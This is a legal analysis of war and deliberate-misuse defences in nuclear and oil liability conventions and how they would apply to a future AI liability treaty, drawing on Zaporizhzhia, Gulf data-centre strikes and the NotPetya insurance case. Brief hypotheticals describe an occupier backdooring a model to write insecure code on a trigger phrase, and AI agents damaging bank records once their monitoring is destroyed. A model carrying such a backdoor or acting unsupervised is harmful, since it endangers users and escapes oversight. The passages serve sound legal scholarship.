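# War, terrorism and deliberate misuse defences in liability conventions, and what they would exclude from an AI convention

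## How liability conventions work and where their exceptions come from

A civil liability convention is a treaty in which states agree in advance who must compensate private victims when a dangerous activity goes wrong, especially when the damage crosses a border. States have written such treaties on similar terms for nuclear plants, oil tankers and a few other hazards. The party that must pay, here called the operator, is the licensee of a nuclear plant or the registered owner of a tanker, for example. It must pay even if nobody proves it was at fault. In return, the treaty usually lets the operator limit what it pays, and excuses it from paying at all in a few listed cases. A provision that excuses the operator is called an exoneration clause, or a defence. This report is about the defences for war and, in some treaties, for any deliberate act by an outsider.

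No liability convention exists for artificial intelligence. Several people who want stronger AI liability rules start from the nuclear treaties, though, and a drafter who copies the liability rules could easily copy the exceptions along with them. What those exceptions would leave unpaid depends first on how the whole machine works. (For AI, "operator" here means the developer of the model unless stated otherwise.)

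### The common design

The first nuclear treaties were the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963. WNTI's *Fundamentals of Nuclear Liability and International Framework* (2026), a fact sheet from a nuclear transport industry body, describes how states overhauled the system after the Chernobyl accident. The oil treaties date from 1969 and 1971. Their 1992 versions appear in *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025), from the IOPC Funds, the international bodies that pay spill victims whom the shipowner does not fully compensate.

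If a tanker runs aground and pollutes a coast, the people who fish there must show that oil from that ship caused their losses. They do not have to show that the master was drunk or the hull rusted through, because the owner's liability is strict, meaning that it needs no proof of fault. The nuclear treaties have the same rule. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020), the official commentary on that convention, gives two reasons for it: an old legal tradition that whoever runs a dangerous activity is responsible for its hazards, and the difficulty of proving negligence in such a technical industry.

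All the claims then go to one defendant, an arrangement lawyers call channelling. The fishing crews cannot sue the tanker's crew, its pilot, its charterer or the salvors, unless one of those people meant to cause the damage or acted recklessly, knowing that it would probably follow. Nuclear channelling is stricter. Victims can sue only the operator, not, for example, the firm that supplied a defective valve. The operator normally cannot recover from the supplier either, because it can recover only from an individual who intended the damage, or where a contract expressly allows it. Without channelling, the Nuclear Energy Agency explains, every supplier would have to insure against the same accident, using up scarce insurance capacity, and victims would wait while defendants sued one another. The oil convention adopted channelling more gradually. The original text, in Admiralty & Maritime Law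 Guide's *International Convention on Civil Liability for Oil Pollution Damage* (1969), shielded only the owner's servants and agents, and even the 1992 version leaves the owner free to pursue third parties afterwards.

A tanker owner's liability is capped at an amount that rises with the ship's tonnage. To use the cap, the owner deposits that amount, or a guarantee for it, with a court, and the claimants share it in proportion to their proven losses. Owners lose the cap if they personally caused the damage on purpose, or recklessly and knowing it would probably result. The Paris Convention instead requires each state to make its operators liable for at least a minimum amount, and allows it to go higher. According to WNTI, Germany, Japan and Switzerland set no upper limit.

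An operator without money cannot compensate victims, so the treaties make insurance compulsory. A tanker carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil in bulk may not trade without a certificate showing insurance or equivalent security up to the owner's liability cap, and victims of a spill, such as fishing crews, can sue the insurer directly. Nuclear operators must also hold cover, but national law determines whether victims can sue their insurers directly.

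A second layer of money supplements the insurance. For oil, it is a compensation fund that pays when the operator does not or cannot pay in full. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year finance it. i-law's *International Maritime Conventions Volume III* describes a limit on the owner's liability, with cargo interests paying the balance through a fund, as one of the original conditions for accepting strict liability. For nuclear accidents, the second layer is mostly public money, first from the state where the accident happened and then, if that is not enough, from all the member states of the supplementary conventions together. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the present United States scheme, under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as one in which ordinary insurers pay first, the nuclear companies collectively pay next, and the government comes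 last. The paper proposes a comparable structure for AI catastrophes.

### The four parts of an exoneration clause

Every exoneration clause answers four questions, and two clauses that look alike can differ on any of them.

Each convention has a closed list of events that excuse the liable party. The oil list covers war and similar events, exceptional natural disasters, damage that a third party intended, and a government's negligent upkeep of lights and other navigational aids. The Paris list is much shorter. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency, it excludes the usual defences of general law (force majeure, acts of God, the intervening act of a stranger) and leaves only armed conflict, hostilities, civil war and insurrection. Terrorism is not on the list. Both systems also let a court reduce or refuse payment to victims who caused their own damage, though not to other victims, and under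 the Paris Convention only if national law allows it.

In this report, a war clause is a defence for armed conflict, and a third-party-intent clause is a defence for damage wholly caused by an outsider who meant to cause it. A treaty with both has an oil-type clause. A treaty with a war clause but no defence for acts by terrorists or other outsiders has a nuclear-type clause. The choice between the two types will matter a good deal for AI, because one of the main worries is misuse, meaning the use of a system by a person who intends harm.

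The exceptions also differ in the causal link they require between the event and the damage. The same paragraph of the oil convention exempts the owner from liability for damage that "resulted from" an act of war and for damage that was "wholly caused" by a malicious outsider. Suppose a saboteur opens a valve on a tanker whose crew had left the deck unguarded. The crew's lapse arguably contributed, so the damage was not wholly the saboteur's doing and the owner pays for all of it. The same lapse might make no difference in a war, because the war exception does not include the word "wholly". Under the Paris test, the nuclear incident must be "directly due" to the conflict.

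The burden of proof decides cases in which nobody can establish what happened. Under the oil convention, the owner must prove that an exception applies. If an explosion sinks a tanker and investigators never learn who caused it, the owner cannot prove the exception and has to pay. The victim has to prove only that the ship's oil caused the loss. Under the nuclear conventions, the claimant must likewise prove that the nuclear incident caused the damage. The Nuclear Energy Agency puts the burden of proof on an operator who blames the victim, but does not say who bears it under the war clause.

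The effect of an exoneration on victims depends on whether they can recover from anyone other than the operator. If a tanker owner is exonerated because of sabotage, the oil fund must compensate victims, since the absence of a liable owner is one of the grounds on which it must pay. If the owner is exonerated because of war, the fund can also refuse to pay under its own war clause. The Paris Convention lets victims of a wartime nuclear incident sue anyone else who was responsible under ordinary law, but not the operator. The operator is not liable for nuclear damage outside the convention even when the convention exonerates it, so it keeps the protection of channelling without the liability that justified it.

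### Four ways to go unpaid

Leaving aside late claims, a victim can end up with no compensation, or too little, in four ways. Exoneration is only one of them, and people often confuse the four.

1. A scope exclusion keeps an activity outside the convention altogether, so that no defence is needed. If a warship leaks fuel onto the same fishing coast, the oil convention does not apply and the fund owes nothing. The crews have ordinary law, and whatever immunity the navy's government can plead against it.
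2. An exoneration applies to an activity inside the convention but excuses the operator because of the cause. A commercial tanker hit by a shell during hostilities is an example.
3. A cap leaves the operator liable but runs out. If proven losses come to twice what the owner and the fund together must pay, each claimant gets about half.
4. An insurance exclusion leaves the operator liable and takes away the money. An owner who deliberately scuttles his own tanker owes the full damage without a cap, but his insurer may refuse to pay because of his wilful misconduct. If he has no other assets, the victims must turn to the fund.

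Exclusions in insurance policies are less likely to leave victims unpaid in the oil system than they would be elsewhere, because the drafters anticipated the problem. An insurer whom a victim sues directly may rely on the liability cap, the owner's own defences (except bankruptcy) and the owner's wilful misconduct. It may use any other exclusion in the policy only against the owner, not against the victim. If an AI convention required insurance but omitted such a rule, which victims were paid would depend on the wording of private policies, at least where the developer could not cover the loss itself.

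A proposal to leave military AI out of a convention is a scope exclusion, so the arguments about it differ from those about a war clause. If an insurer refuses to cover terrorism, the developer still owes compensation.

### The three reasons for excusing an operator

Lawyers and negotiators usually defend exoneration clauses on one of three grounds.

One reason for the exceptions is that the operator could not have prevented the event. Strict liability is meant to make the party in control of a hazard take care, but a shipowner cannot prevent a naval battle by being careful. The oil convention's defence for natural disasters reflects this reasoning, covering only phenomena that are "exceptional, inevitable and irresistible". The Nuclear Energy Agency applies the same reasoning to deny operators most of the classic defences, because the people running a plant can take whatever precautions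 are possible, while potential victims have no means of protecting themselves.

Another reason for exceptions is that some events are a matter for the state. Governments start wars, fight them and put down insurrections, so on this view the whole community should bear the cost, rather than the company that happened to own what was hit. This is the only reason the Nuclear Energy Agency gives for the war clause in the Paris Convention.

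The last is that nobody can insure the risk. Compulsory insurance works only if insurers will sell it, and an operator that must carry unlimited war risk may find no seller. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) uses the classical criteria for insurability, usually credited to Berliner (1982), which include whether losses occur at random, how large the largest possible loss is, and whether the insurer knows enough about the risk to price it. An intended loss is not random in the ordinary sense, and a war can damage thousands of policyholders at once. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, makes a version of this argument about AI in general. It holds that traditional insurance cannot handle the extreme risks of frontier models and proposes catastrophe bonds, which pass the risk to investors, who lose their money if the disaster happens. *When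 Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that governments have often stepped in where insurers would not, but warns that a badly designed state guarantee creates severe moral hazard, in which people take less care because somebody else bears the loss.

### Where AI stands

No state or international body appears to have published a draft AI liability treaty by early December 2026. The existing AI treaties and drafts cover other subjects. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which Stoyanova discusses in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, binds states to principles of human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The main subjects of IEAI's draft *Munich Convention on AI, Data and Human Rights* (2024) include prohibited uses and human rights. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would prohibit anyone from building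 superintelligence, and the proposal in Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* would pause AI development once safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable.

Liability proposals also exist below the treaty level. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study for its legal affairs committee, recommends strict liability for high-risk systems with a single responsible operator. This is close to the convention model but meant for EU law. Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, makes frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm and contains no defence for war, terrorism or misuse. It names only one defence, that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly, and forbids it. For developers who publish a model's weights (the numbers that make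 up a trained model), the bill covers only "reasonably foreseeable" harm within five years of release. A court could use that phrase to exclude some of the harm that a war, terrorism or misuse defence would have excluded.

Scholars who draw on the nuclear treaties have mostly borrowed the rules that establish and fund liability, rather than the exceptions. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, looks for a way to compensate victims of cross-border AI harm and finds several features of nuclear liability worth considering: strict liability, channelling, and layers of private, national and international money. Tran does not offer a finished design and acknowledges several obstacles. States would have to agree on what counts as an AI incident. A small company that builds on another company's model may be unable to bear the liability, and choosing the right party to hold liable may be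 close to infeasible in such a fragmented industry. Public funding could also leave the public covering losses from a commercial technology while private companies keep the profits.

Tran devotes two sentences to defences. In one, Tran states that no nuclear convention excuses the operator for terrorism or deliberate attack, which agrees with the official commentary on the Paris Convention. In the other, Tran cites the convention's 2004 revision to claim that it also rejects exemptions for natural disasters, armed conflict, hostilities and civil war. Tran is right about natural disasters but wrong about the rest. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency's commentary on the revised text, the operator is not liable for incidents directly due to armed conflict, hostilities, civil war or insurrection. Copying the nuclear model would therefore bring in a war clause, which a reader relying on Tran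 would not expect. Tran elsewhere lists cyber sabotage and terrorist exploitation of AI-enabled infrastructure among the growing cross-border risks, but does not discuss whether a developer should pay for them.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes that developers of frontier models carry strict, exclusive and capped liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The definition might depend on the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, for instance) or the target, such as critical infrastructure. Trout gives three main reasons for making insurance mandatory. First, a developer facing losses far beyond its assets has too little reason to care about the losses it could not pay for. Second, the leading developers are likely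 to be those who most underestimate the danger, and a premium would charge them for that danger before an accident. Third, insurers with a large stake in avoiding one rare disaster would inspect developers, pay for safety research and press for stricter rules, as Trout argues nuclear insurers have done.

Trout's companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), proposes a compulsory government indemnity for losses too large for any insurer. Developers would pay a fee for it on each large training run. To set the fee, the government would survey experts, including the developers, and use a scoring method that rewards answers more common than the respondents predicted. In theory, honesty is each respondent's best strategy as long as they expect most of the others to be honest. The older nuclear indemnity fee was a plant's maximum power multiplied by a fixed number, so it gave the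 owner no reason to run the plant more safely.

Neither of Trout's papers contains a war clause or a third-party-intent clause. The first mentions defences only in a parenthesis, which keeps the defences that the claimant wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit his own losses. Yet the listed threats include chemical and biological weapons, which plainly involve attackers. If a third party used a model to make such a weapon, the developer would seem to be liable under Trout's proposal, though Trout never says so. Under an oil-type clause, the developer would have at least an arguable defence.

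## Armed conflict, hostilities and insurrection

The nuclear and oil treaties differ on sabotage and terrorism, but all of them excuse the operator for war, in almost the same words. The drafters knew one another's work. Horbach and Brown recount in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 111* (2024) that some negotiators of the Vienna Convention wanted to adopt the war clause of a 1962 convention on nuclear-powered ships, which listed war, hostilities, civil war and insurrection. The 1969 oil convention has the same list, and the Vienna Convention differs only in using "armed conflict" instead of "war".

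### The clauses side by side

| Clause | Events listed | What the event must have caused | Causal link | Who must prove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Convention, Article 9 | armed conflict, hostilities, civil war, insurrection | the nuclear incident | "directly due to" | not stated |
| Vienna Convention of 1963, Article IV(3)(a) | the same | the nuclear incident | "directly due to" | not stated |
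| Vienna Convention as amended in 1997, Article IV(3) | the same | the nuclear damage | "directly due to" | the operator |
| Oil pollution liability convention, Article III(2)(a) | war, hostilities, civil war, insurrection | the pollution damage | "resulted from" | the shipowner |

The older nuclear texts do not specify who must prove that an exception applies, but this probably changes little. Horbach and Brown argue that the operator carries the burden anyway, because its liability is absolute (the Vienna Convention's word for strict) unless it can prove an exception. The burden could easily decide a case. In March 2022 Ukraine's defence ministry accused the Russian army of attacking an experimental reactor in Kharkiv, while Russia's defence ministry accused Ukrainian saboteurs of mining the site. If radiation had escaped, the operator would probably have been exempt under Ukraine's account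 but liable under Russia's. If a court could not tell which account was true, the operator would have had to pay.

Another change in the 1997 text may matter more. It requires the *damage* to be directly due to the fighting, whereas the 1963 text requires this of the *incident*. Suppose shelling cracks a reactor building and the operator waits two days before warning anybody downwind. Under the 1963 text, the operator is not liable to anyone, because the incident was directly due to the shelling. Under the 1997 text, a woman who fell ill because nobody told her to leave can argue that her illness was directly due to the delay.

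The Paris war clause survived the 2004 revision, which came into force in January 2022. Tran's mistake on this point may come from the revision's removal of a different defence, for grave natural disasters. The official 1982 commentary listed such disasters alongside war and insurrection as grounds for exoneration, while the Nuclear Energy Agency's current commentary omits them and keeps the other grounds.

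### Which events count

Modern law divides armed conflicts into international ones, between states, and non-international ones, typically between a government and an organised armed group. The treaty lists do not follow that division exactly.

Horbach and Brown take their definition of "armed conflict" from the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts and codifies international law. States are in an armed conflict when they resort to armed force against each other, with no minimum length or scale, so one salvo of missiles could be enough. Fighting between a government and an organised armed group has to be protracted to count, so one night of shooting between police and a militia would not qualify.

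The negotiators replaced "invasion" with "hostilities" in an early draft of the Vienna text. They thought "invasion" suggested troops, ships or aircraft on foreign territory, and they wanted a term that covered attacks without a physical presence there. "Hostilities" clearly covers a missile launched across a border, but whether it covers a cyberattack outside any war is disputed.

"Civil war" and "insurrection" cover fighting inside a country. The Nuclear Energy Agency treats these two as political disturbances, and armed conflict and hostilities as international disturbances. *Playing with Fire at the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant* (Novotná and Handrlica, 2024) instead reads "armed conflict" as covering both international and non-international conflict. It adds, relying on International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) guidance, that an act of civil war or insurrection may be equivalent to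 an act of non-international armed conflict.

Under both readings, the operator is excused in a long civil war, but the results can differ for a short revolt. Suppose mutinous officers hold a city for three days before loyal troops retake it, and a firefight during that time damages a plant there. In ordinary speech, that is an insurrection. But it may be too brief to count as a non-international armed conflict, and if "insurrection" means the same thing, the operator is liable. At the Vienna negotiations, the British delegation described the listed events as circumstances in which "law and order might break down", which gives some support for a high threshold. It is unclear whether three days of mutiny in one city would meet that description.

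The oil convention's "war" looks narrower than "armed conflict", because a lawyer could argue that a war needs a declaration or at least a recognised state of war. In practice, the next word in the list, "hostilities", covers most of the conflicts this reading would leave out. A tanker owner whose ship was hit by a missile in an undeclared conflict would rely on that word instead.

At least on the wording, the defence does not depend on which side fired or whether the attack was lawful. Ukrainian and Russian forces have both fought around the Zaporizhzhia plant, and an operator there would need to show that a shell caused the release, but not whose shell it was. The laws of war give nuclear power stations, dams and dykes special protection, but an illegal strike on a power station is still an act of hostilities, so the operator can rely on the defence.

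### Why war excuses the operator

Not everyone at the Vienna negotiations was persuaded by the official reason for exonerating operators in war, which was that war is the responsibility of the state as a whole. According to Horbach and Brown, the committee preparing the text was at one stage undecided about whether war should exonerate the operator automatically, and there was no full agreement that it should exonerate the operator at all.

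One delegate, who was worried about countries such as Japan, argued that people can prevent a war but not an earthquake. If an operator escapes liability for war for the official reason, that the whole nation is responsible for it, the delegate thought it would be odd to hold the same operator more responsible for an earthquake. The delegate also warned that insurance against either would be exorbitant, if anyone sold it. Another representative addressed the obvious objection that any such exception might leave victims with nobody to sue, replying that war differed from natural disaster in this respect because the combatants would be liable if ordinary law made them so.

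From this record Horbach and Brown conclude that the negotiators meant to excuse operators only where they had no control at all. They find a parallel in an American licensing case, *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968). After the Cuban missile crisis, opponents of two planned reactors in southern Florida pointed to the danger of enemy attack. The court held that Congress did not expect applicants to prove that their plants could withstand any attack by a foreign enemy. It would be strange to license a plant without requiring it to withstand such attacks and then blame the operator for the damage, although strict liability does not depend on fault.

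A war defence can be justified by the state's responsibility for war damage or by the operator's lack of control, and the choice affects how broad the clause should be. If the justification is state responsibility, the defence should cover all damage that a war causes, including damage that a careful operator could have avoided. If it is lack of control, the defence should not cover damage that the operator could have prevented. Damage from a bombing would fall under both versions, but damage at an occupied plant still run by its own staff may fall only under the first.

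Neither reason compels a state to use the defence. According to comments on the draft Vienna text, national law could restrict the exonerations further. Horbach and Brown take this to mean that a state may make its operators liable even for war damage, provided the state guarantees the compensation as a last resort. Ukraine has not made its operators liable for such damage.

### "Directly due to" and "resulted from"

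In October 2022, shelling cut the Zaporizhzhia plant's last external power supply. A reactor without outside power depends on diesel generators to keep its fuel cool. The generators worked, and there was no release. If there had been one, and Russian forces had caused the power loss, Horbach and Brown think the operator could probably have used the war clause. "Directly" therefore does not seem to require that a shell hit the reactor itself.

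In a variant of this example, shelling cuts the nuclear plant's power, and the diesel generators fail to start because the operator has skipped their maintenance for a year. The fuel overheats and radioactive material drifts over the nearest town.

Under the nuclear wording of the war clause, the townspeople would have a good argument that the incident was directly due to the dead generators, and that the shelling only exposed a fault that any storm could have exposed. The operator would probably have to pay. Under the oil wording, the operator would have the better case. The release would not have happened without the shelling, so in an ordinary sense it resulted from the shelling, and the clause does not require a direct connection. A court might still find the shelling too remote a cause, since legal systems do not usually trace causes back indefinitely, but the wording would give less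 support for that finding.

Insurers use a third, wider formula than either of these. Horbach and Brown report that nuclear insurers recently introduced an exclusion for loss "directly or indirectly occasioned by" war, invasion, hostilities and similar events. They had also heard that reinsurance for Zaporizhzhia and Chernobyl had ended and that the policies of Ukraine's other plants now contained the new exclusion. In the generator example, the operator would then be liable under the treaty but uninsured for that liability.

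The Vienna Convention requires the state to make up the difference when insurance falls short, up to the operator's liability limit, as the IAEA's *The 1997 Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* explains. Ukraine's limit, according to Novotná and Handrlica, is 150 million special drawing rights, a unit based on several currencies. That was roughly 205 million dollars at the May 2020 rate, which is not much for a serious reactor accident.

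An AI convention could easily reproduce this mismatch. If it adopted the nuclear conventions' narrow causal link and insurers kept their broad exclusion, developers would be liable for damage caused indirectly by war but would have no insurance for it. The oil conventions' wording would close that gap by making fewer developers liable, but fewer victims could then claim compensation from them.

### The Zaporizhzhia plant

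Russian forces shelled the training centre and an administrative building at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in early March 2022, defeated the Ukrainian troops defending it, and have held it since. The plant has six reactors and supplied more than a fifth of Ukraine's electricity in 2020. Its licensed operator is Energoatom, a Ukrainian state company. After Russia declared the region annexed in September 2022, the Russian state nuclear company Rosatom took over running the plant.

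Ukraine and Russia are both parties to the 1963 Vienna Convention, so it would govern a nuclear accident in Ukraine, and Ukrainian courts would hear the claims. Lawyers have argued since 2022 about how those courts should decide. They agree that the operator owes nothing if an artillery strike causes a release, but they disagree about liability for nearly everything that happens under occupation after the shelling stops.

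Morgandi and Betin (2022), in *Legal Implications of the Military Operations at the Chernobyl and Zaporizhzhya*, treat the seizure of a plant as itself an act of armed conflict. They find it unclear, though, whether the clause extends to an accident that happens later because Russian forces interfered with safety monitoring, or were simply careless. They still consider Energoatom more likely to remain exonerated for as long as the occupation lasts. Chernobyl, which Russian troops also took and then formally handed back on 31 March 2022, gives them a contrast. In the absence of further fighting, liability for later accidents there should attach to the Ukrainian operator again. (Morgandi and Betin name Energoatom as the operator of both sites. Horbach and Brown name a separate state enterprise for Chernobyl.)

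Horbach and Brown are much less generous to the operator. They think occupation alone does not affect the operator's liability if the plant continues to run safely. An operator whose staff could still come and go as usual would struggle to show that a release was directly due to war. They allow an exception if the occupiers meant to cause an accident or let one happen. Even then, if the occupiers were not acting for a state, or were only loosely connected to one, Horbach and Brown would call it terrorism and hold the operator liable. They conclude that the Ukrainian operator remains liable unless a military attack on the plant directly causes the release.

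Horbach and Brown's conclusion is narrower than their reasoning supports. If the test is whether the operator had any control, the defence should also cover an operator whose engineers are locked out of the control room by soldiers, even if nobody fired a shot. They raise that scenario early on but do not clearly resolve it. They concede that the convention leaves no room for nuance about occupied plants and suggest revisiting the clause.

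Novotná and Handrlica conclude that an artillery strike exonerates the operator but Russian interference with safety monitoring does not. The two earlier articles they discuss don't go that far. Morgandi and Betin leave open whether interference exonerates the operator. Horbach and Brown refuse to treat occupation as an excuse when safe operation "is not otherwise jeopardised", but interference with monitoring plainly jeopardises it.

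Under the clause's wording, the operator is probably liable for an accident caused by a careless occupier. Running a power station badly is not an act of hostilities, and an accident two years after the seizure is hard to describe as directly due to it. But the reasons for holding an operator liable are weakest in this case, because Energoatom could neither prevent the accident nor insure against it, and a foreign army made the mistake. Deliberate interference is harder to classify. An officer who orders engineers to disconnect a radiation monitor so that he can put ammunition beside it is acting for a military purpose, and a court could reasonably call that an act of armed conflict.

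### Who the operator is under occupation

Novotná and Handrlica propose another route to compensation: treating Rosatom as the operator. The Vienna Convention defines the operator as the person "designated or recognized" by the state where the plant stands. Novotná and Handrlica argue that the drafters added "recognized" to cover plants run without a valid licence, and that the convention is meant to place liability on whoever is actually in control. At Zaporizhzhia that is Rosatom. They stress that calling Rosatom the operator would identify who must pay but would not legitimize the occupation.

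The paper's reading also better explains its conclusion about interference. If Rosatom is the operator, a mistake by Russian soldiers is hardly an outside event that should excuse it from liability.

Horbach and Brown examine much of the same material and reach the opposite conclusion, that military occupation is not enough to move liability away from the Ukrainian operator and the Ukrainian state. They accept that physical control matters to some extent in the convention. When nuclear fuel travels between two plants, for instance, liability passes to the receiving operator once it takes charge of the fuel, unless a contract provides otherwise. The negotiators also noted that the operator might be the owner, the possessor or the person in actual control of a plant. But that note leaves the answer to the law of the state where the plant stands, and it concerns plants for which the state has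 given no express authorisation, whereas Ukraine did authorise an operator, Energoatom.

The text better supports Horbach and Brown's position. The IAEA commentary also states, in a note about transport, that an operator must be designated by the state where the installation is, and Ukraine is very unlikely to designate Rosatom.

Rosatom's liability would also have two odd consequences. The convention makes the state where the plant stands guarantee payment when an operator's insurance falls short, so on a literal reading Ukraine would be guaranteeing the debts of the Russian company occupying its plant. And if a shell caused the release, Rosatom, which the Russian state owns, could still invoke the war clause, because the clause has no exception for an operator whose own government started the war.

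### A bombed data centre

In early March 2026 Iranian drones hit facilities of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, in the Gulf. Amazon said that drones had "directly struck" two data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that another had damaged a third, in Bahrain, by landing nearby (Fortune, 2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and in some cases water used to fight the fires did further damage. Amazon had at first said only that "objects" had struck a site in the Emirates, causing sparks and fire (w.media, *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*). It then attributed the damage to the conflict.

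The disruption went on for months. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit Amazon's central data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that Amazon's data centres in Bahrain and the Emirates were still offline in mid-September. Two days later, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reported that customers in both countries had permanently lost data.

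Most of this damage would satisfy even the strict nuclear link. The two direct hits clearly would. The drone in Bahrain missed the building, but its blast did physical damage, and the wording doesn't require a hit. (Horbach and Brown's conclusion, which refers to an attack directed against the installation, could exclude a stray drone aimed at something else.) The water damage came from people putting out a fire the drone had started, and few courts would call that an independent cause. Lost data is a harder case. The strike destroyed the machines, but whether a customer lost every copy of its data depended on where the customer or Amazon had chosen to store the copies.

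These losses came from computers being unavailable, not from anything an AI system did. Nuclear power is a poor comparison here, because a bombed reactor can release its fuel over several countries, while a bombed data centre stops working. An AI convention would be relevant only if the strike led to harm through an AI system, which usually requires another step after the strike.

One such step is a switch to a backup. Suppose a hospital uses a large model to check drug doses. A missile destroys the data centre where the model runs, and the developer's software automatically sends the requests to a smaller model that nobody has tested for this purpose. The smaller model approves a fatal dose. If the clause uses "directly due to", the patient's family can argue that the death was directly due to the developer's choice of backup, whereas if it uses "resulted from", the developer can reply that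 the backup would not have been in use without the missile.

A strike could also destroy the safeguards but leave the system running. A developer might run its AI agents in one country and the software that monitors them in another. If a missile destroys the monitoring and the agents damage a bank's records overnight, the causes include both the war and a design that let the agents continue without supervision. The design flaw is comparable to the skipped maintenance in the generator example, and a developer could plausibly have overlooked it.

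Both examples favour the narrow link. The developer cannot stop a missile, but it can decide in advance how its systems will respond to the loss of a data centre, and "resulted from" would excuse it for deciding badly. "Directly due to" would excuse rather little in bombing cases, because a bomb's direct effect on an AI system is usually to switch it off.

The official reason for the clause also fits data centres poorly. A nuclear plant, its licence and its state guarantee all belong to one country, so it is clear which state bears responsibility "as a whole". In the Gulf, an American company owned the facilities, two other countries hosted them, and Iran attacked them. The customers could have been anywhere. If a patient in Kenya died because a model in Bahrain went down, it is not obvious which nation should bear the cost instead of the developer, and there would be little reason to choose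 Kenya.

### A data centre seized and kept running

The reports from the Gulf describe attacks from the air, so we have to infer from the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant what would happen if soldiers captured a data centre and kept it running. Suppose an army occupies a city where a developer runs its model for businesses across the region. The local technicians keep coming to work, and customers abroad notice no change.

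If the model then produces the same faulty engineering advice for a customer as it would have before the invasion, the occupation did not cause the damage. Horbach and Brown's view of a plant that still runs safely applies with little change, and the developer is liable.

The case is harder if the occupiers cut the developer off from the copy of its model in the occupied city. The developer discovers a dangerous flaw and repairs every other copy within a day, but cannot reach this one. A week later, that copy causes damage the repair would have prevented. This closely resembles interference with safety monitoring at a nuclear plant, and the answers would divide in the same way. Morgandi and Betin's approach leaves the developer's liability uncertain. Novotná and Handrlica would not excuse the operator, though they may well regard the occupier as the operator. Under a pure control test, the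 developer should not be liable.

If the occupiers themselves use the model to attack an enemy's power grid, the damage is directly due to hostilities, and either wording would excuse the developer.

A developer may be able to erase its model from a data centre remotely, or to store it in encrypted form and withhold the key. Energoatom had no such option at Zaporizhzhia, because it could not remove the reactors before the troops arrived or make them harmless from a distance. A court that applied the control test rigorously would ask whether the developer could have erased or locked the model, and how many hours it had. A developer that left its model running as an army approached, to keep the region's subscription income, would have a weak claim to have been helpless.

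In Morgandi and Betin's account of Chernobyl, liability returned to the Ukrainian operator with control of the site when the occupation ended. A developer that gets its data centre back after an occupation may also get back a model that the occupiers have altered, for example so that it writes insecure software whenever a certain phrase appears in a request. If the developer puts that model back into service and the damage comes a year later, the cause is an act of war, but the developer has had a year to check the model. It would have a fair chance of escaping liability if the defence covers damage that "resulted from" an act of war, but probably not if the damage must be "directly due to" one.

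The dispute over Rosatom would arise again under an AI convention, but the drafters could settle it in advance. If the convention defined the operator as the company that developed the model, liability would not pass to an occupier that seized the building. The developer would be liable unless the war clause excused it, in which case nobody would be liable under the convention. If the convention instead defined the operator as whoever runs the model, the occupying army or its contractor would become the operator of the captured copy, while the developer stayed liable for the copies it still ran elsewhere. This second definition would assign liability to whoever has control, but victims of the captured copy would have to sue the army or its contractor.

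## State-backed attacks short of war, and military AI

A war clause is easiest to apply when an army has shelled or seized something. It does not settle whether the defence applies when a government breaks into foreign computer systems in peacetime, or when armed forces run their own AI. For peacetime hacking, the question is whether it can amount to "hostilities". No court appears to have decided this under a liability convention, so the nearest evidence comes from an insurance dispute.

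### Merck and the NotPetya malware

By April 2017, intruders had broken into the company that makes M.E.Doc, accounting software that firms in Ukraine use to send tax data to the government. They hid malicious code in the software's routine updates, and on 27 June malware now known as NotPetya began encrypting customers' files. Merck, an American drug maker, had received the updates through a server in Ukraine. The malware reached about 10,000 of Merck's machines within ninety seconds and eventually more than 40,000, according to the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023). It spread to at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it hit the country's largest oil producer.

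Merck held 26 "all risks" property policies, with $1.75 billion of cover above a $150 million deductible. Many of its insurers settled, but eight disputed $699,475,000 of cover. They relied on an exclusion for loss caused by "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its forces or its agents.

The insurers conceded that "warlike" might not fit, so they relied on "hostile", which they read as covering anything a government does out of ill will. Their consultants, Kroll, had concluded with high confidence that people working for Russia were very likely behind the attack. Merck disputed that, but neither the trial judge nor the appeal court had to decide it. The appeal court held that the exclusion required military action, so it did not cover an attack on a supplier of accounting software and its commercial customers, even if a government had ordered it. The court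 declined to say which cyberattacks the exclusion might cover. New Jersey's highest court agreed to hear the case, but the insurers settled in January 2024, just before oral argument, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends 'Warlike' Act Claim* (2024). The terms are confidential.

Two older cases the court reviewed show roughly where the line falls. In one, a military flare drifted onto a milk plant near Saigon and burned it, and the judge treated the fire as a result of hostilities although nobody had identified the aircraft. In the other, two merchant ships in a wartime convoy collided because of bad navigation, and the court held that the collision was not a war loss, even though the ships were sailing together only because of the war.

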